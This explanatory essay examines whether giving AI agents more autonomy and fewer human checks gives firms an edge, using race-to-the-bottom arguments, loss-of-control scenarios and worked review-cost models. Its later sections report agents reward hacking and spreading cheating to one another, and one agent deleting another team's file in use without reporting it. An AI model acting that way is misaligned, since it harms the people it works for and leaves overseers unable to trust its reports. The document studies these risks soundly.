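# Whether giving AI more autonomy gives firms a competitive edge

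## The argument that competition forces firms to hand decisions to AI

A firm that uses artificial intelligence (AI) has to decide how much autonomy to give the system, meaning how much it does between one human decision and the next. An insurer, for example, can have a clerk approve every decision on a claim, have someone check a sample each month, or let the system pay any claim under a set amount by itself. Some writers on AI risk argue that competition will steadily increase autonomy, because firms that pay people to check the work will lose customers to firms that do not. This kind of process, in which each firm lowers its safeguards to avoid losing business to rivals that do so, is usually called a race to the bottom.

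AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out several steps towards a goal without a human instruction for each one, have made the choice starker. An agent handling a claim might read the file, look up the policy, write to the customer and order the payment. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents are attractive partly because people need to specify less, and that agents produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. Checking every step can therefore use up much of the time the agent saves.

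The argument matters to AI safety because it concludes that human control over AI will be weak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree about how likely that is. Many such scenarios depend on a system that can evade oversight and tends to do so. In the competitive version, people gradually give up control themselves because each decision to delegate is profitable. If extensive delegation is not profitable, firms lose that motive. Armies, which do not depend on customers, could still hand over control, and so could managers who wrongly believe that delegating is profitable.

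### Four premises and a conclusion

The argument runs as follows.

1. AI makes work cheaper or faster at the quality customers require.
2. More autonomy, with fewer human checks, makes the work cheaper or faster still.
3. The gain reaches the firm's revenue or profit.
4. The bold firm takes business from cautious rivals before its errors catch up with it.

Conclusion: cautious firms must loosen their controls or shrink.

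Each premise can fail while the ones before it hold. Suppose two insurers buy the same system, and one stops reviewing the system's decisions. The system may draft decisions quickly but so badly that clerks spend the saved time correcting them, so AI doesn't reduce costs. Or clerks may work better with the system than without it, while the system alone pays fraudulent claims that a clerk would have caught. Or the system may work well alone, but buying the software and reorganizing the department may cost as much as the insurer saves. Or the insurer that stopped reviewing decisions may save money, cut its premiums and grow for a year, then be sued for wrongly refusing a series of claims.

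A firm can gain an advantage from giving AI more autonomy without earning higher profits. If every insurer but one stops having people review AI decisions and passes the savings on to customers, no insurer's profit rises, but the one that still pays for reviews has higher costs than all its competitors. The argument is about how firms compare with each other at a given time, so flat profits across a whole industry would not refute it.

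### Selection, displacement and bottlenecks

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety gave an early and full statement of the argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), partly through a story he labels speculative. In the story, AI systems become cheaper and more capable, and firms give them more work. People check the outputs carefully at first, but after months or years in which nothing needs correcting, firms drop the checks for efficiency. They also give vaguer instructions. A company whose AI has produced good advertisements from detailed briefs, for example, finds it quicker to ask for a new campaign based on past successes. The AI needs wider powers to pursue such open-ended goals, so firms may give it access to bank accounts, control over other AI systems and the authority to hire and fire. Hendrycks writes that if the systems are highly skilled at these tasks,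 companies and countries that resist will "simply be outcompeted".

Dropping a check that has stopped finding errors, as the firm in this story does, looks like good management. The check may have stopped finding errors because the system made none, or because the checkers stopped noticing them. Mitchell and colleagues describe how such lapses can arise from "approval fatigue", in which users who approve one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. Whether the firm gains from dropping the check depends heavily on which cause is at work, and the firm cannot tell that from the record alone.

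The story rests on a general claim about selection. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three, since firms will adapt systems to different uses, copy what works and abandon the rest. He expects looser constraints to spread, because a system told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it. As evidence that competition already erodes safety, he cites the field's move from programs like the chess computer Deep Blue, whose explicit rules people could inspect, to deep-learning systems that perform better and are much harder to understand. Developers did give up transparency for performance, but the argument about firms requires evidence that a firm gains on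 its rivals by reviewing less of what its AI does, which this history does not provide.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion without assuming that AI is selfish or scheming. They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state in small steps, even if AI systems never coordinate to seize power. As AI gets better and faster at decisions about investment, supply chains and the use of resources, they write, companies that keep strict human oversight "would likely find themselves at a significant competitive disadvantage", possibly one so large that they could not compete.

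Proponents of this argument give several reasons to expect the pressure to be strong and hard to reverse. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Firms that employ people must pay minimum wages and social security contributions and follow safety rules, and few equivalent requirements apply to software. Firms that expect to automate a task also stop training people in it, which leaves fewer people able to take the work back.

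This whole argument is a forecast. The passage on competitive pressure cites two books about AI in business but doesn't compare strictly supervised firms with loosely supervised ones. Most of the other reasons explain why firms would use AI rather than why they would leave it unsupervised. Being cheap to copy and lightly regulated gives software an advantage over staff, but it doesn't make the software's errors less expensive.

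The newest version of the argument concerns the companies that build AI. In November 2026, the research organization Apollo Research published *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), which divides what it calls "Handoff" into delegating research work to agents, delegating the review of that work, and delegating decisions about what to research and release. People still make most of these decisions. Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to reduce human control over them, and they explain this with Amdahl's law, under which the part of a process that nobody speeds up limits the speed of the whole. If human steps take a share *h* of the original time and everything else becomes *k* times faster, the process takes *h* + (1 − *h*)/*k* of the time it used to take.

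In a hypothetical project that takes 100 hours, 10 of them human review, dropping the review would save a tenth of the time. If AI then does the other 90 hours of work in 9, the project takes 19 hours, and dropping the review would save more than half the time. The temptation to drop it has grown, even though the review is no slower or less useful than before. This is the best available reason to think that adopting AI leads firms to remove checks. However, the calculation counts only time. If the review catches errors that would cost the firm more than a 10-hour delay, the firm still loses by dropping it.

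Pistillo and colleagues also note that AI companies expect an early lead in AI to grow and last once AI systems help build their successors. If they are right, a company could profit from acting boldly even if its errors surfaced later, because its rivals might never catch up. An insurer can't expect that kind of lead, so the argument could hold for AI developers but not for most of the firms that buy from them.

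*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) makes a related argument using an economic model of firms that replace workers with AI. In the model, "No firm can afford to be the one that holds back", even though together the firms destroy demand that all of them need. The problem is worst in fragmented industries, not among dominant technology firms. The model has one sector, one period and identical firms, so it does not cover the situation in dispute here, in which one firm gives AI more autonomy than a more cautious firm does and the resulting errors appear later.

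### The case that careless automation loses money

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor expect the market to push firms to keep control of AI instead. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI, like electricity, will be transformative but slow to spread, because organizations have to change before they can benefit. They predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI, mainly because of market forces. They write that poorly controlled AI "will be too error prone to make business sense".

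Narayanan and Kapoor start from the same temptation that worries Hendrycks. Firms will always want AI to complete larger tasks from end to end, since human steps are slow. But this makes it harder for people to follow and correct what the system does, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the resulting risks to naturally limit how much control firms give up. Their main business example is self-driving cars, where they see the more careful companies doing better.

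Some people use "human in the loop" to mean that a person must approve every decision or action of the system. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in most settings this gives up so much of the benefit of automation that the person becomes a rubber stamp or the arrangement "is outcompeted by a less safe solution". But they argue that such approval is only one form of oversight, and an extreme one. A firm can also audit a system before and during use, monitor it and step in when it behaves unexpectedly, set a threshold at which it stops automatically, limit its access to what the task requires, and make its actions reversible. The insurer could let an agent pay small claims without review, cap the daily total and audit a sample.

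The two camps agree that a firm which approves every step will tend to lose, but they expect different things to happen once firms stop doing so. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people can closely oversee AI labor once it is too fast, large and complex for them to follow. Narayanan and Kapoor think firms will switch to cheaper controls and keep most of the protection. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, they write that control does not seem particularly hard even without alignment, meaning without success in making a system act as its developers and users intend. The two camps therefore disagree about whether light controls catch enough costly errors, at a low enough cost, to leave a firm better off than it would be with no controls.

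Narayanan and Kapoor accept that races to the bottom on safety have been common where firms could push the costs of accidents onto others, and they want regulation to fill the gaps. By July 2026 Narayanan was putting more weight on politics. In a keynote address in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said that keeping AI from running companies would take policy and hard political work, with no guarantee of success, which is a less confident position than the essay's line about business sense. He also said that many companies that rushed to automate with agents were discovering the limits, the costs and even legal liabilities. He argued that, for the time being, an agent can be only two of three things: general-purpose, automated, and deployed where the stakes are high. This limit reflects present reliability, so better systems could overturn it.

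### What kind of evidence bears on which premise

In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan measures each stage of a technology's spread differently: AI models by benchmarks (standard tests), products by "uplift studies" of how much AI helps people, early adoption by surveys, and the later reorganization of work by economic indicators. The four premises similarly need separate evidence, because evidence for one is often used to support another.

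Testing whether AI makes work cheaper or faster calls for randomized trials, in which researchers randomly assign people, tasks or firms to conditions with or without AI. Random assignment spreads skill and motivation across both groups, so researchers can attribute a clear difference in results to the AI. Without it, AI users may outperform non-users only because the better workers took up AI first. The trial must also measure quality, because faster work is no gain if customers send it back.

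A trial's estimate usually comes with a confidence interval, a range that shows how far chance could have moved the result. If the study were repeated many times, a 95% interval calculated each time would contain the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions. Suppose a trial finds that people with AI finish 10% faster, with a 95% interval from 5% slower to 25% faster. That result is consistent with both a large gain and a small loss, so it doesn't justify claiming either that AI speeds people up or that it makes no difference.

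A trial that compares using AI with not using it cannot show whether more autonomy benefits firms. For that, both groups have to use the same or a similar system, with one group letting it do more between human decisions or checking less of its work. Ideally, the trial would test these two changes separately, because a system can take long sequences of steps under close monitoring or short ones with no monitoring.

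Evidence on whether saved time leads to revenue or profit comes from companies' pilot projects and accounts. Firms rarely adopt AI at random, and profitable firms can better afford to experiment, so a correlation between adoption and profit may exist because profit leads to adoption. Findings about pilots depend on what researchers count as failure and how long they wait for results. Most firm-level data also record only whether a firm uses AI, not how closely anyone supervises it.

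Showing that bold firms take business from cautious ones requires cases where both competed in the same market with similar technology for long enough that errors came to light. There are few such cases, and the firms in them also differ in money, management and luck. A bold firm that is still growing may not have made its worst error yet, and one that has collapsed may have failed for other reasons.

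## What counts as aggressive autonomy, and what counts as an edge

A firm practices aggressive autonomy when it delegates more to AI, or checks its work less, than comparable firms with similar technology do at the same time. If every insurer stopped reviewing small claims in the same month, none would be aggressive by this definition, although all would have less control than before.

### Adoption, autonomy and oversight

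Discussions of AI in business often conflate adoption (how widely a firm uses AI), autonomy, and oversight (the means people keep to prevent, notice or reverse the AI's errors). Consider three imaginary insurers. At Alder, all 2,000 employees draft letters with a chatbot, but a person starts, reads and sends every letter. Adoption is high and autonomy is low. Birch uses AI only for an agent that pays small travel claims overnight without human approval. Birch caps the nightly total, and its auditors check a sample each week. Cedar uses AI in the same way, but with no cap and no audit. Birch and Cedar both have low adoption and high autonomy, and differ only in oversight.

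Autonomy also differs from capability, meaning how well a system performs. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues (2025) treat autonomy as a design decision that a developer can make separately from capability. They define it by the user's role, which ranges from an operator who directs the work to an observer who only watches. But according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which can't show how much involvement an agent requires from its user. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes a company procedure that keeps the two apart. What an agent can do limits the levels of autonomy the company will consider, and a risk assessment then determines which level it allows. The definition of aggressive autonomy specifies similar technology because a firm that delegates more when it has a better system may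 be no bolder than its rivals.

### A scale of automation and what it leaves out

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, set out a widely used scale for decisions that a person and a computer share:

1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
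5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it chooses to.
10. It decides and does everything, and ignores the person.

An insurer's agent is at level 5 if it pays a claim only after a clerk clicks "approve", and at level 6 if it pays unless the clerk objects within an hour.

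Parasuraman and colleagues split work into gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They let each stage have its own level of automation instead of using one number for the whole system. A fraud detector might gather and analyze data with hardly any human involvement while an investigator makes every decision.

Even a separate level for each stage misses a lot. The scale rates one decision at a time, so a clerk who approves a single payment and a manager who approves a 200-step plan are both at level 5, though the manager's agent does far more before a person decides anything again. The level also reflects how the firm designed the approval, even if the person giving it pays no attention. And it covers only control over the decision at hand, so Birch's agent is at the same level as Cedar's despite Birch's cap and audits.

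In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) argues that placing autonomy on a single line leads designers to assume that more automation must mean less human control. He puts automation and control on separate axes, so that a system can be high on both, like a surgical robot that lets a surgeon make more precise incisions. Airbags are high on automation and low on control, because there is no time for a person to approve each deployment. For such devices he calls for extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use.

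### Three hard cases

Waymo delegates all of the driving to its robotaxis, which puts them near the top of the scale. It also keeps a lot of control by choosing the streets, testing the cars on them before carrying passengers, and monitoring the fleet. Waymo delegates more than a rival that keeps a safety driver in every car, and it may well check more too. It still counts as aggressive under the definition, because delegating more is enough. If Waymo beats that rival, its success is evidence that delegating more work gives a firm an edge, but not that removing controls does.

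Suppose a chatbot drafts an insurer's replies to customers and clerks must approve each one. Formally, this is level 5 with complete review. If the clerks click "approve" without reading, the chatbot is in effect writing to customers by itself. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which adapts the scale to software security, likewise does not count an operator as oversight if that person cannot do the job. Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, considers this lapse a constant risk of delegation, because handing over routine work frees people partly by letting them stop following how it gets done. He recommends reviewing at least a sample of the output. A firm could also time the approvals, count how often clerks change a draft, and plant errors to see how many they catch. Without figures like these, a company's assurance that it keeps a "human in the loop" is weak evidence of how much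 it checks, and a survey may record an aggressive firm as a cautious one.

The last case is a coding agent that may change any file, at a firm that keeps a full history so its engineers can undo every change. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action that depends on the tools and how hard it is in practice to roll back, not on who approved it. The agent has high autonomy, but being able to undo its work is a form of oversight if somebody notices the fault. If a bad edit goes unnoticed for a month, engineers can still restore the old code, but customers will have used faulty software for that month, and restoring the code can't make a leaked password secret again.

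Users seem to care about this difference. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. The students most wanted the agent to ask first when it was emailing a professor (4.65 on a five-point scale). Checking the files for a graded assignment had higher stakes but was easier to verify, and it did not cause the same loss of trust. Irreversible actions may be only a small part of what agents do. According to figures from the AI company Anthropic, as summarized by jc-aiwiki, they make up 0.8% of the calls that agents make to outside tools through its public interface. Of all such calls, 80% have safeguards and 73% have a human in the loop, though that doesn't show how closely the human looks. A firm could assign its reviewers to the irreversible 0.8% and let the rest run, which would combine high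 autonomy with well-placed oversight.

### Where developers and firms draw the line

We can only call a firm aggressive if we know what is normal. The best recent evidence comes from software. For *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) emailed a survey to 8,000 developers at Microsoft. They received 1,193 replies and analyzed the 448 that remained after they removed incomplete and uninformative ones. The developers described in their own words where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. Three language models from different companies then sorted the 1,535 resulting answers by the highest level of autonomy the developer would accept, using fixed rules and a majority vote. Two researchers coded a sample by hand and agreed closely with the result.

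The study used a simpler scale of five levels. At level 1 AI has no role, and at level 2 it only suggests. At level 3 it does the work, but nothing takes effect until the developer signs off. At level 4 it decides and acts unless the developer vetoes, and at level 5 it acts with minimal human involvement. The median answer was level 3. About 74% of answers stopped at level 3 or below, 10% accepted level 4 and 16% accepted level 5. The line moved with the type of work:

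| Type of work | Median level accepted | Odds of accepting more autonomy, relative to development |
|---|---|---|
| Development (coding, fixing bugs) | 3 | 1 |
| Quality and risk (testing, code review, security) | 3 | 1.67 |
| Infrastructure and operations | 3 | 0.79 (no clear difference) |
| Design and planning | 2 | 0.42 |
| Mentoring, communication, learning, documentation | 2 | 0.33 |

Developers were more willing to let AI produce work for them when they felt less accountable for the task, and more willing to let it decide without their sign-off when the task was mentally demanding. The second finding is a little worrying, because demanding work is presumably the hardest to check. People with more AI experience also accepted more autonomy.

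These are the wishes of individual employees at one company that is keen on AI, so they give a rough benchmark but don't establish what firms permit. About a quarter of these employees would let AI-written changes take effect without sign-off, so a team that does this at a company like Microsoft in 2026 goes further than most of them would allow.

Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, looked at what people have set agents up to do. They collected "skill" files, which are written instructions that tell an agent how to do a particular job, from the code-sharing site GitHub, and had 887,568 after filtering. They used a language model to score how similar in meaning each file's description was to each of 17,951 work tasks in a US government database. They then averaged the scores for each task and combined the averages into an index for 748 occupations, giving more weight to an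 occupation's more important tasks. Computer programmers scored highest, at 0.191, and oral and maxillofacial surgeons lowest, at 0.041.

Lee and colleagues measure what they call "delegated exposure", as distinct from what AI can do, what available tools offer and what people use AI for. Their index had a rank correlation of 0.56 with a measure of AI capability, 0.47 with a measure of available tools and only 0.26 with a measure of actual use of the chatbot Claude. A correlation of 1 would mean that two measures put the occupations in the same order, and 0 that the orders were unrelated. So figures on chatbot use are a poor guide to which work people hand to agents, though at least half of all occupations scored close to zero on Claude use, which weakens that comparison.

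Because the index averages over every file, a single excellent skill for dentists hardly moves the dentists' score, and a collection from a site for programmers will favor work that resembles programming. The index also includes published skills whether or not anyone runs them every day. It is evidence about delegation, but it doesn't measure whether anyone makes money or how much oversight remains, since a skill file may tell the agent to stop for approval at each step.

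### From saved time to a lasting edge

If AI halves the time a clerk at an insurer needs to write a letter, productivity rises only if the clerk uses the saved time to get more done at the same quality. Profit rises only if the insurer can sell the extra output or cut its spending by more than the AI costs. The insurer has a competitive edge only if its profit, growth or chance of survival improves relative to its rivals', and the edge lasts only if they can't catch up.

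Suppose several firms make the same product for $10 a unit and sell it for $11. One of them uses AI to cut its cost to $8. Its rivals do the same within a year, and competition then lowers the price by $2, to $9.

| | Unit cost | Price | Profit per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every firm, before AI | $10 | $11 | $1 |
| First mover, during its lead | $8 | $11 | $3 |
| First mover and the firms that copied it | $8 | $9 | $1 |
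| A firm that never copied | $10 | $9 | −$1 |

If the first mover sells a million units a year, its lead is worth $2 million. If the changeover cost $3 million, the firm lost money by going first, unless it used the year to win customers who stayed. After that year, customers keep the whole saving. No firm earns more per unit than it did before, but the firm that never copied the change loses a dollar on every unit. Competition can therefore force firms to adopt a change that gives none of them a lasting advantage.

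The pressure to drop oversight depends on where the $2 saving comes from. Suppose $1.70 comes from using AI at all and $0.30 from letting it work without review. A firm that adopts AI but keeps its reviewers has a cost of $8.30 a unit and still earns $0.70 at the new price, before counting the value of the errors its reviewers catch. It is at a disadvantage, but it isn't about to go out of business. Studies that compare firms with AI to firms without it measure the whole $2, but only the $0.30 gives firms a reason to drop oversight.

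The usual test of whether an advantage will last comes from the management scholar Jay Barney. In *Firm resources and sustained competitive advantage* (2000, first published in 1991), he asks whether the resource behind the advantage is valuable, rare, hard to imitate and hard to substitute. A patented drug with no equivalent meets all four criteria until the patent runs out. A delivery van is valuable, but it fails the test because any competitor can buy one.

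Barney applied a version of this test to AI with David Wingate and Barclay Burns in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why AI Will Not Provide Sustainable Competitive Advantage* (2025). They accept that AI is valuable and expect some "transitory" advantages, but argue that it is neither unique to any firm nor hard to copy. In their main example, several startups sell AI therapists built on similar models, so the products will perform about the same. One may lead for a while with better prompts or training data, but the lasting winner will be the company with, say, relationships that bring in patients. Barney uses the same reasoning in the University of Utah's *Don’t look to AI for a competitive advantage* to argue that firms will have no choice: "Because AI is literally going to change everything, everyone will have to change." The article also relies on some claims about what AI can't do, such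 as solve problems unlike those in its training data, which have not held up well, but the argument about copying doesn't depend on them.

*The Headless Firm* (2026) locates a firm's advantage in the combination of its own data, its ways of measuring quality and the tools it connects to the AI, rather than in the model itself. Emails, negotiation records and notes on how staff handled unusual cases are hard for outsiders to get, and a system that learns from them improves as the firm uses it. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) and *Going Headless?* (2026) both draw on the economist David Teece, who argued that when competitors can imitate a technology, the profits go to whoever owns the other assets needed to sell it. For example, the British company EMI invented the CT scanner, but other companies with those assets made most of the money.

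Wingate and his co-authors anticipated the point about data. They replied that most models learn from the same sources, that artificial data is improving, and that firms will soon need only a small, easily obtained amount of their own data to adapt a model. This prediction is more convincing for general skills such as writing letters than for an insurer's 20-year record of which claims turned out to be fraudulent. There is some evidence that reorganized work is harder to copy than software. The consultancy McKinsey found that banks' use of mobile apps rose between 2018 and 2022 without the leaders pulling further ahead, but that the gap widened where banks built digital tools and AI into every stage of a customer's dealings with them. However, McKinsey sells advice on such projects, and the banks that carried them out may simply have been better run already.

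Autonomy alone does badly on Barney's test. If Cedar profits from letting its agent pay claims unreviewed, a rival with the same agent can change the same setting in an afternoon. The rival would need longer to learn which claims the agent gets wrong, because a firm learns this by running the agent on many claims and checking the results. The firm best placed to remove a check safely may therefore be one that has reviewed claims carefully for years.

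### What an ideal test would compare

The ideal test would give similar firms the same AI, randomly assign how much autonomy each firm allows it and how closely the firm checks its work, and then track the firms' profit, growth and survival for years.

The AI has to be the same because systems improve quickly. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of Anthropic's internal figures, the success rate of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. An improved system could account for both changes, so they don't show that intervening less made the work go better.

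The test would also have to cover several separate markets. When a customer leaves a cautious firm for a bold one, the difference between the two firms grows by two customers, although the industry has gained none. This difference is the right measure of an edge, but it would exaggerate what firms gain if all of them become bold. Researchers could estimate both effects by making most firms bold in some markets and only a few in others.

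The test has to run for years because the worst errors are rare. Suppose a loosely supervised firm has a 1 in 200 chance each year of an error that ruins it. If researchers followed 100 such firms, the chance of seeing no ruinous error would be about 61% over one year (0.995¹⁰⁰) and still about 22% over three. The results would then include all the firms' savings on checking but would not reflect the risk of ruin.

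## When removing human checks pays: a worked calculation

An insurer that lets an AI agent decide claims can estimate whether it pays to have people review the agent's decisions. It needs four numbers:

- *p*, the chance that the agent gets a claim wrong
- *L*, the insurer's loss from one wrong decision
- *d*, the share of wrong decisions that reviewers catch
- *r*, the cost of reviewing one claim

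Without review, errors cost the insurer *p* × *L* per claim on average. Reviewers prevent a share *d* of that loss, so review is worth keeping when

*r* < *d* × *p* × *L*

Suppose an error costs $500 (*L*), reviewers catch 80% of errors (*d*), and a review costs $5 (*r*). If the agent gets 2% of claims wrong, review saves 0.8 × 0.02 × $500 = $8 per claim, which is $3 more than it costs. If the agent gets 0.5% wrong, review saves only $2, so the insurer gains $3 per claim by removing it. The break-even error rate is *r*/(*d* × *L*), or 1.25%.

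This calculation assumes that the insurer bears the whole loss. If customers bear 60% of it, because few of those wrongly refused complain, an error costs the insurer only $200. At an error rate of 2%, review then saves the insurer $3.20 per claim, less than the $5 it costs, so the insurer drops the reviewers even though they prevent $8 of total harm per claim. A court or regulator could make review worthwhile for the insurer again by raising its own cost per error above $312.50.

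The cost of a review varies as much as the error rate does. Comparing a date with the form it came from takes seconds, while checking whether the insurer should have refused a claim can take nearly as long as deciding the claim from scratch. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on AI in regulated firms, concludes that a tool pays even with full review if checking is much cheaper than producing the output, but not if checking costs nearly as much as deciding. It advises buyers to ask whether a system can detect when it is wrong and whether they can trace its citations, since both affect how long a review takes.

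### Checking only the riskiest tasks

Some claims are much more likely to go wrong than others. Suppose the riskiest 20%, such as large claims or ones with missing documents, contain 70% of the errors. Reviewing only those costs $1 per claim, averaged over all claims, and prevents 70% of the losses that full review would prevent. Before subtracting the review cost, that saves an average of $5.60 per claim at a 2% error rate and $1.40 at 0.5%.

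| Gain per claim compared with no review | Review everything | Review the riskiest 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of claims wrong | $3.00 | $4.60 |
| 0.5% of claims wrong | −$3.00 | $0.40 |
| 2% wrong, insurer bears 40% of the loss | −$1.80 | $1.24 |

Targeted review beats both full review and no review in every row. When the agent gets 2% of all claims wrong, it gets 7% of the risky claims wrong and 0.75% of the others. The break-even rate of 1.25% lies between the two, so the insurer should review only the risky claims.

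But the insurer has to know which claims are risky. At a 0.5% error rate, the 20% of claims it selects for review must contain at least half of the errors, or the reviewers cost more than they save. Some kinds of error may never look risky. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this problem for US food-assistance payments, comparing a system in which people review only the payments that AI flags with one that also keeps some ordinary review. When the AI flagged every error of the types it could detect, 21 jurisdictions reached the target with flags alone and 27 with the combined system, which could also find errors in payments the AI had not flagged.

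### Queues and tired reviewers

Reviewers have limited time, so an hour spent on one claim delays every claim behind it. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models this delay for a team that checks AI drafts. A reviewer should check a draft when its chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of the reviewer's time divided by the product of the review's effectiveness and the loss from an error. This is essentially the insurer's condition rearranged, except that the cost of the reviewer's time rises as the queue gets longer. In one of the paper's calculations, drafts become riskier on average, which creates more work and raises the threshold for checking from a 10.6% chance of error to 32.9%. Similarly, after a storm, when claims are more numerous and harder, an insurer's reviewers might let through claims that they would have checked in a quiet week.

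Skipping a check can also make the queue longer, because some of the missed errors come back as repairs. In another of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI it takes half an hour of review, but 15% of tasks return later and need more than two hours of repair on average. The average time per task, including repairs, falls to 51 minutes. But if the team would be busy half the time doing everything by hand, their formula gives an average wait of 42 minutes with AI and 33 without, because a few long repairs delay the other tasks. A firm that tracked only average handling time would see an improvement while its customers waited longer. AI shortens the wait only if the team would be busy more than about 76% of the time without it.

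Reviewers are also prone to approval fatigue, which lowers *d*. If the agent gets 2% of claims wrong and tired reviewers catch only 20% of the errors, they find 4 per 1,000 claims, as many as attentive reviewers would find if the agent got only 0.5% wrong. In both cases the review saves $2 and costs $5, so the insurer would do better to drop it than to leave it unchanged. With the worse agent, however, it would do better still by getting its reviewers to read claims attentively again.

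*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) recommends recording the result of each review: whether the reviewer corrected an error, accepted an error, changed something that was right, or passed an unclear case to someone else. The simple condition leaves out the cost of changing correct decisions. If the insurer's reviewers wrongly changed 1% of the correct decisions they saw, at $500 each, the insurer would lose about as much as it spends on the reviews.

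### Errors that come together

If errors are independent, a firm that processes enough tasks can rely on the average error rate. But AI errors often have a common cause. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) studies a system in which several AI workers vote on an answer and a verifier can overrule them. The paper's harsher case has nine workers, each wrong 20% of the time in ordinary conditions. In one case out of ten, a shared failure makes each of them wrong 90% of the time. With these figures, a unanimous vote is wrong about 24% of the time and a five-to-four vote about 21%, because unanimity is often a sign of the shared failure. Unanimous votes are therefore no safer to trust than close ones. A fixed checking budget is best used first on the votes where a check reduces errors most. If the verifier has the same fault as the workers, checking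 the unanimous votes may achieve nothing.

Agents can also learn to cheat from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. "Reward hacking" means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Even after seeing an AI reviewer reject a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents cheated. A firm that estimated *p* from an agent working alone could therefore be far too optimistic about a team of agents.

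If errors cluster in time, a firm can check more after an error and less after a stretch without errors. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, found some evidence of clustering in recorded coding sessions, where knowing about recent errors improved predictions of the next ones. They then trained a program to decide when a person should take over a simulated project. The program scored better than leaving either the AI or the person in charge throughout. It put the person in control 0.9% of the time when past errors had half the baseline effect on future ones, 46.4% at the baseline, and 73.6% at one and a half times the baseline.

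The cost of human work mattered just as much. Raising it from 25% below the baseline to 25% above cut the person's share of the time from 76.0% to 13.7%. These results come from a simulator whose rules Yan and colleagues chose, but they suggest that a modest change in wages near the break-even point could turn a closely supervised process into a mostly autonomous one.

### Rare losses that can sink a firm

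Losses vary widely between incidents, which a single figure for *L* does not show. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* describes a project, Reward Hacking in the Wild, that collected 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving and had a language model rate the damage. The model rated 40.7% as negligible, 38.1% as minor, 17.1% as significant and 3.4% as severe. Nobody verified the reports, and people probably post about bad incidents more often than trivial ones. Even so, if a severe incident cost only 20 times as much as a significant one, the severe incidents would account for about 80% of the two groups' combined losses. A firm that estimated *L* from a few months of ordinary mistakes could therefore leave out most of the loss.

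The largest losses can put a firm out of business. Suppose our insurer handles 100,000 claims a year with the better agent, so dropping review gains it $300,000 a year but raises the yearly chance of a ruinous error by 0.4 percentage points. The gain exceeds the expected loss if the insurer is worth less than $75 million ($300,000 divided by 0.004). A startup worth $5 million should therefore drop review, and an established insurer worth $1 billion should keep it, even though they use the same agent on the same claims. So a startup may take more risk than an established firm just because it has less to lose.

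### The same policy with different models

*L* and *r* depend largely on the task, but *p* depends heavily on which AI model a firm uses. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Across 20 models, the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios, ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

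Gray Swan's scenarios give agents an opportunity to cheat, which most real tasks may not. As a rough illustration, suppose one claim in 20 gives the insurer's agent such an opportunity, that the agent then cheats as often as it did in Gray Swan's test, and that it makes no other errors. With the earlier figures for loss and detection, full review would save:

| Model | Cheating in Gray Swan's test | Implied error rate | Saving from review per claim |
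|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.04% | $0.16 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 0.21% | $0.82 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 0.93% | $3.72 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 2.5% | $10.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 3.1% | $12.56 |

A review costs $5, so dropping reviews would save money with the first three models and lose money with the last two. An insurer that copied a rival's profitable decision to stop reviewing claims could lose money if it bought a cheaper model.

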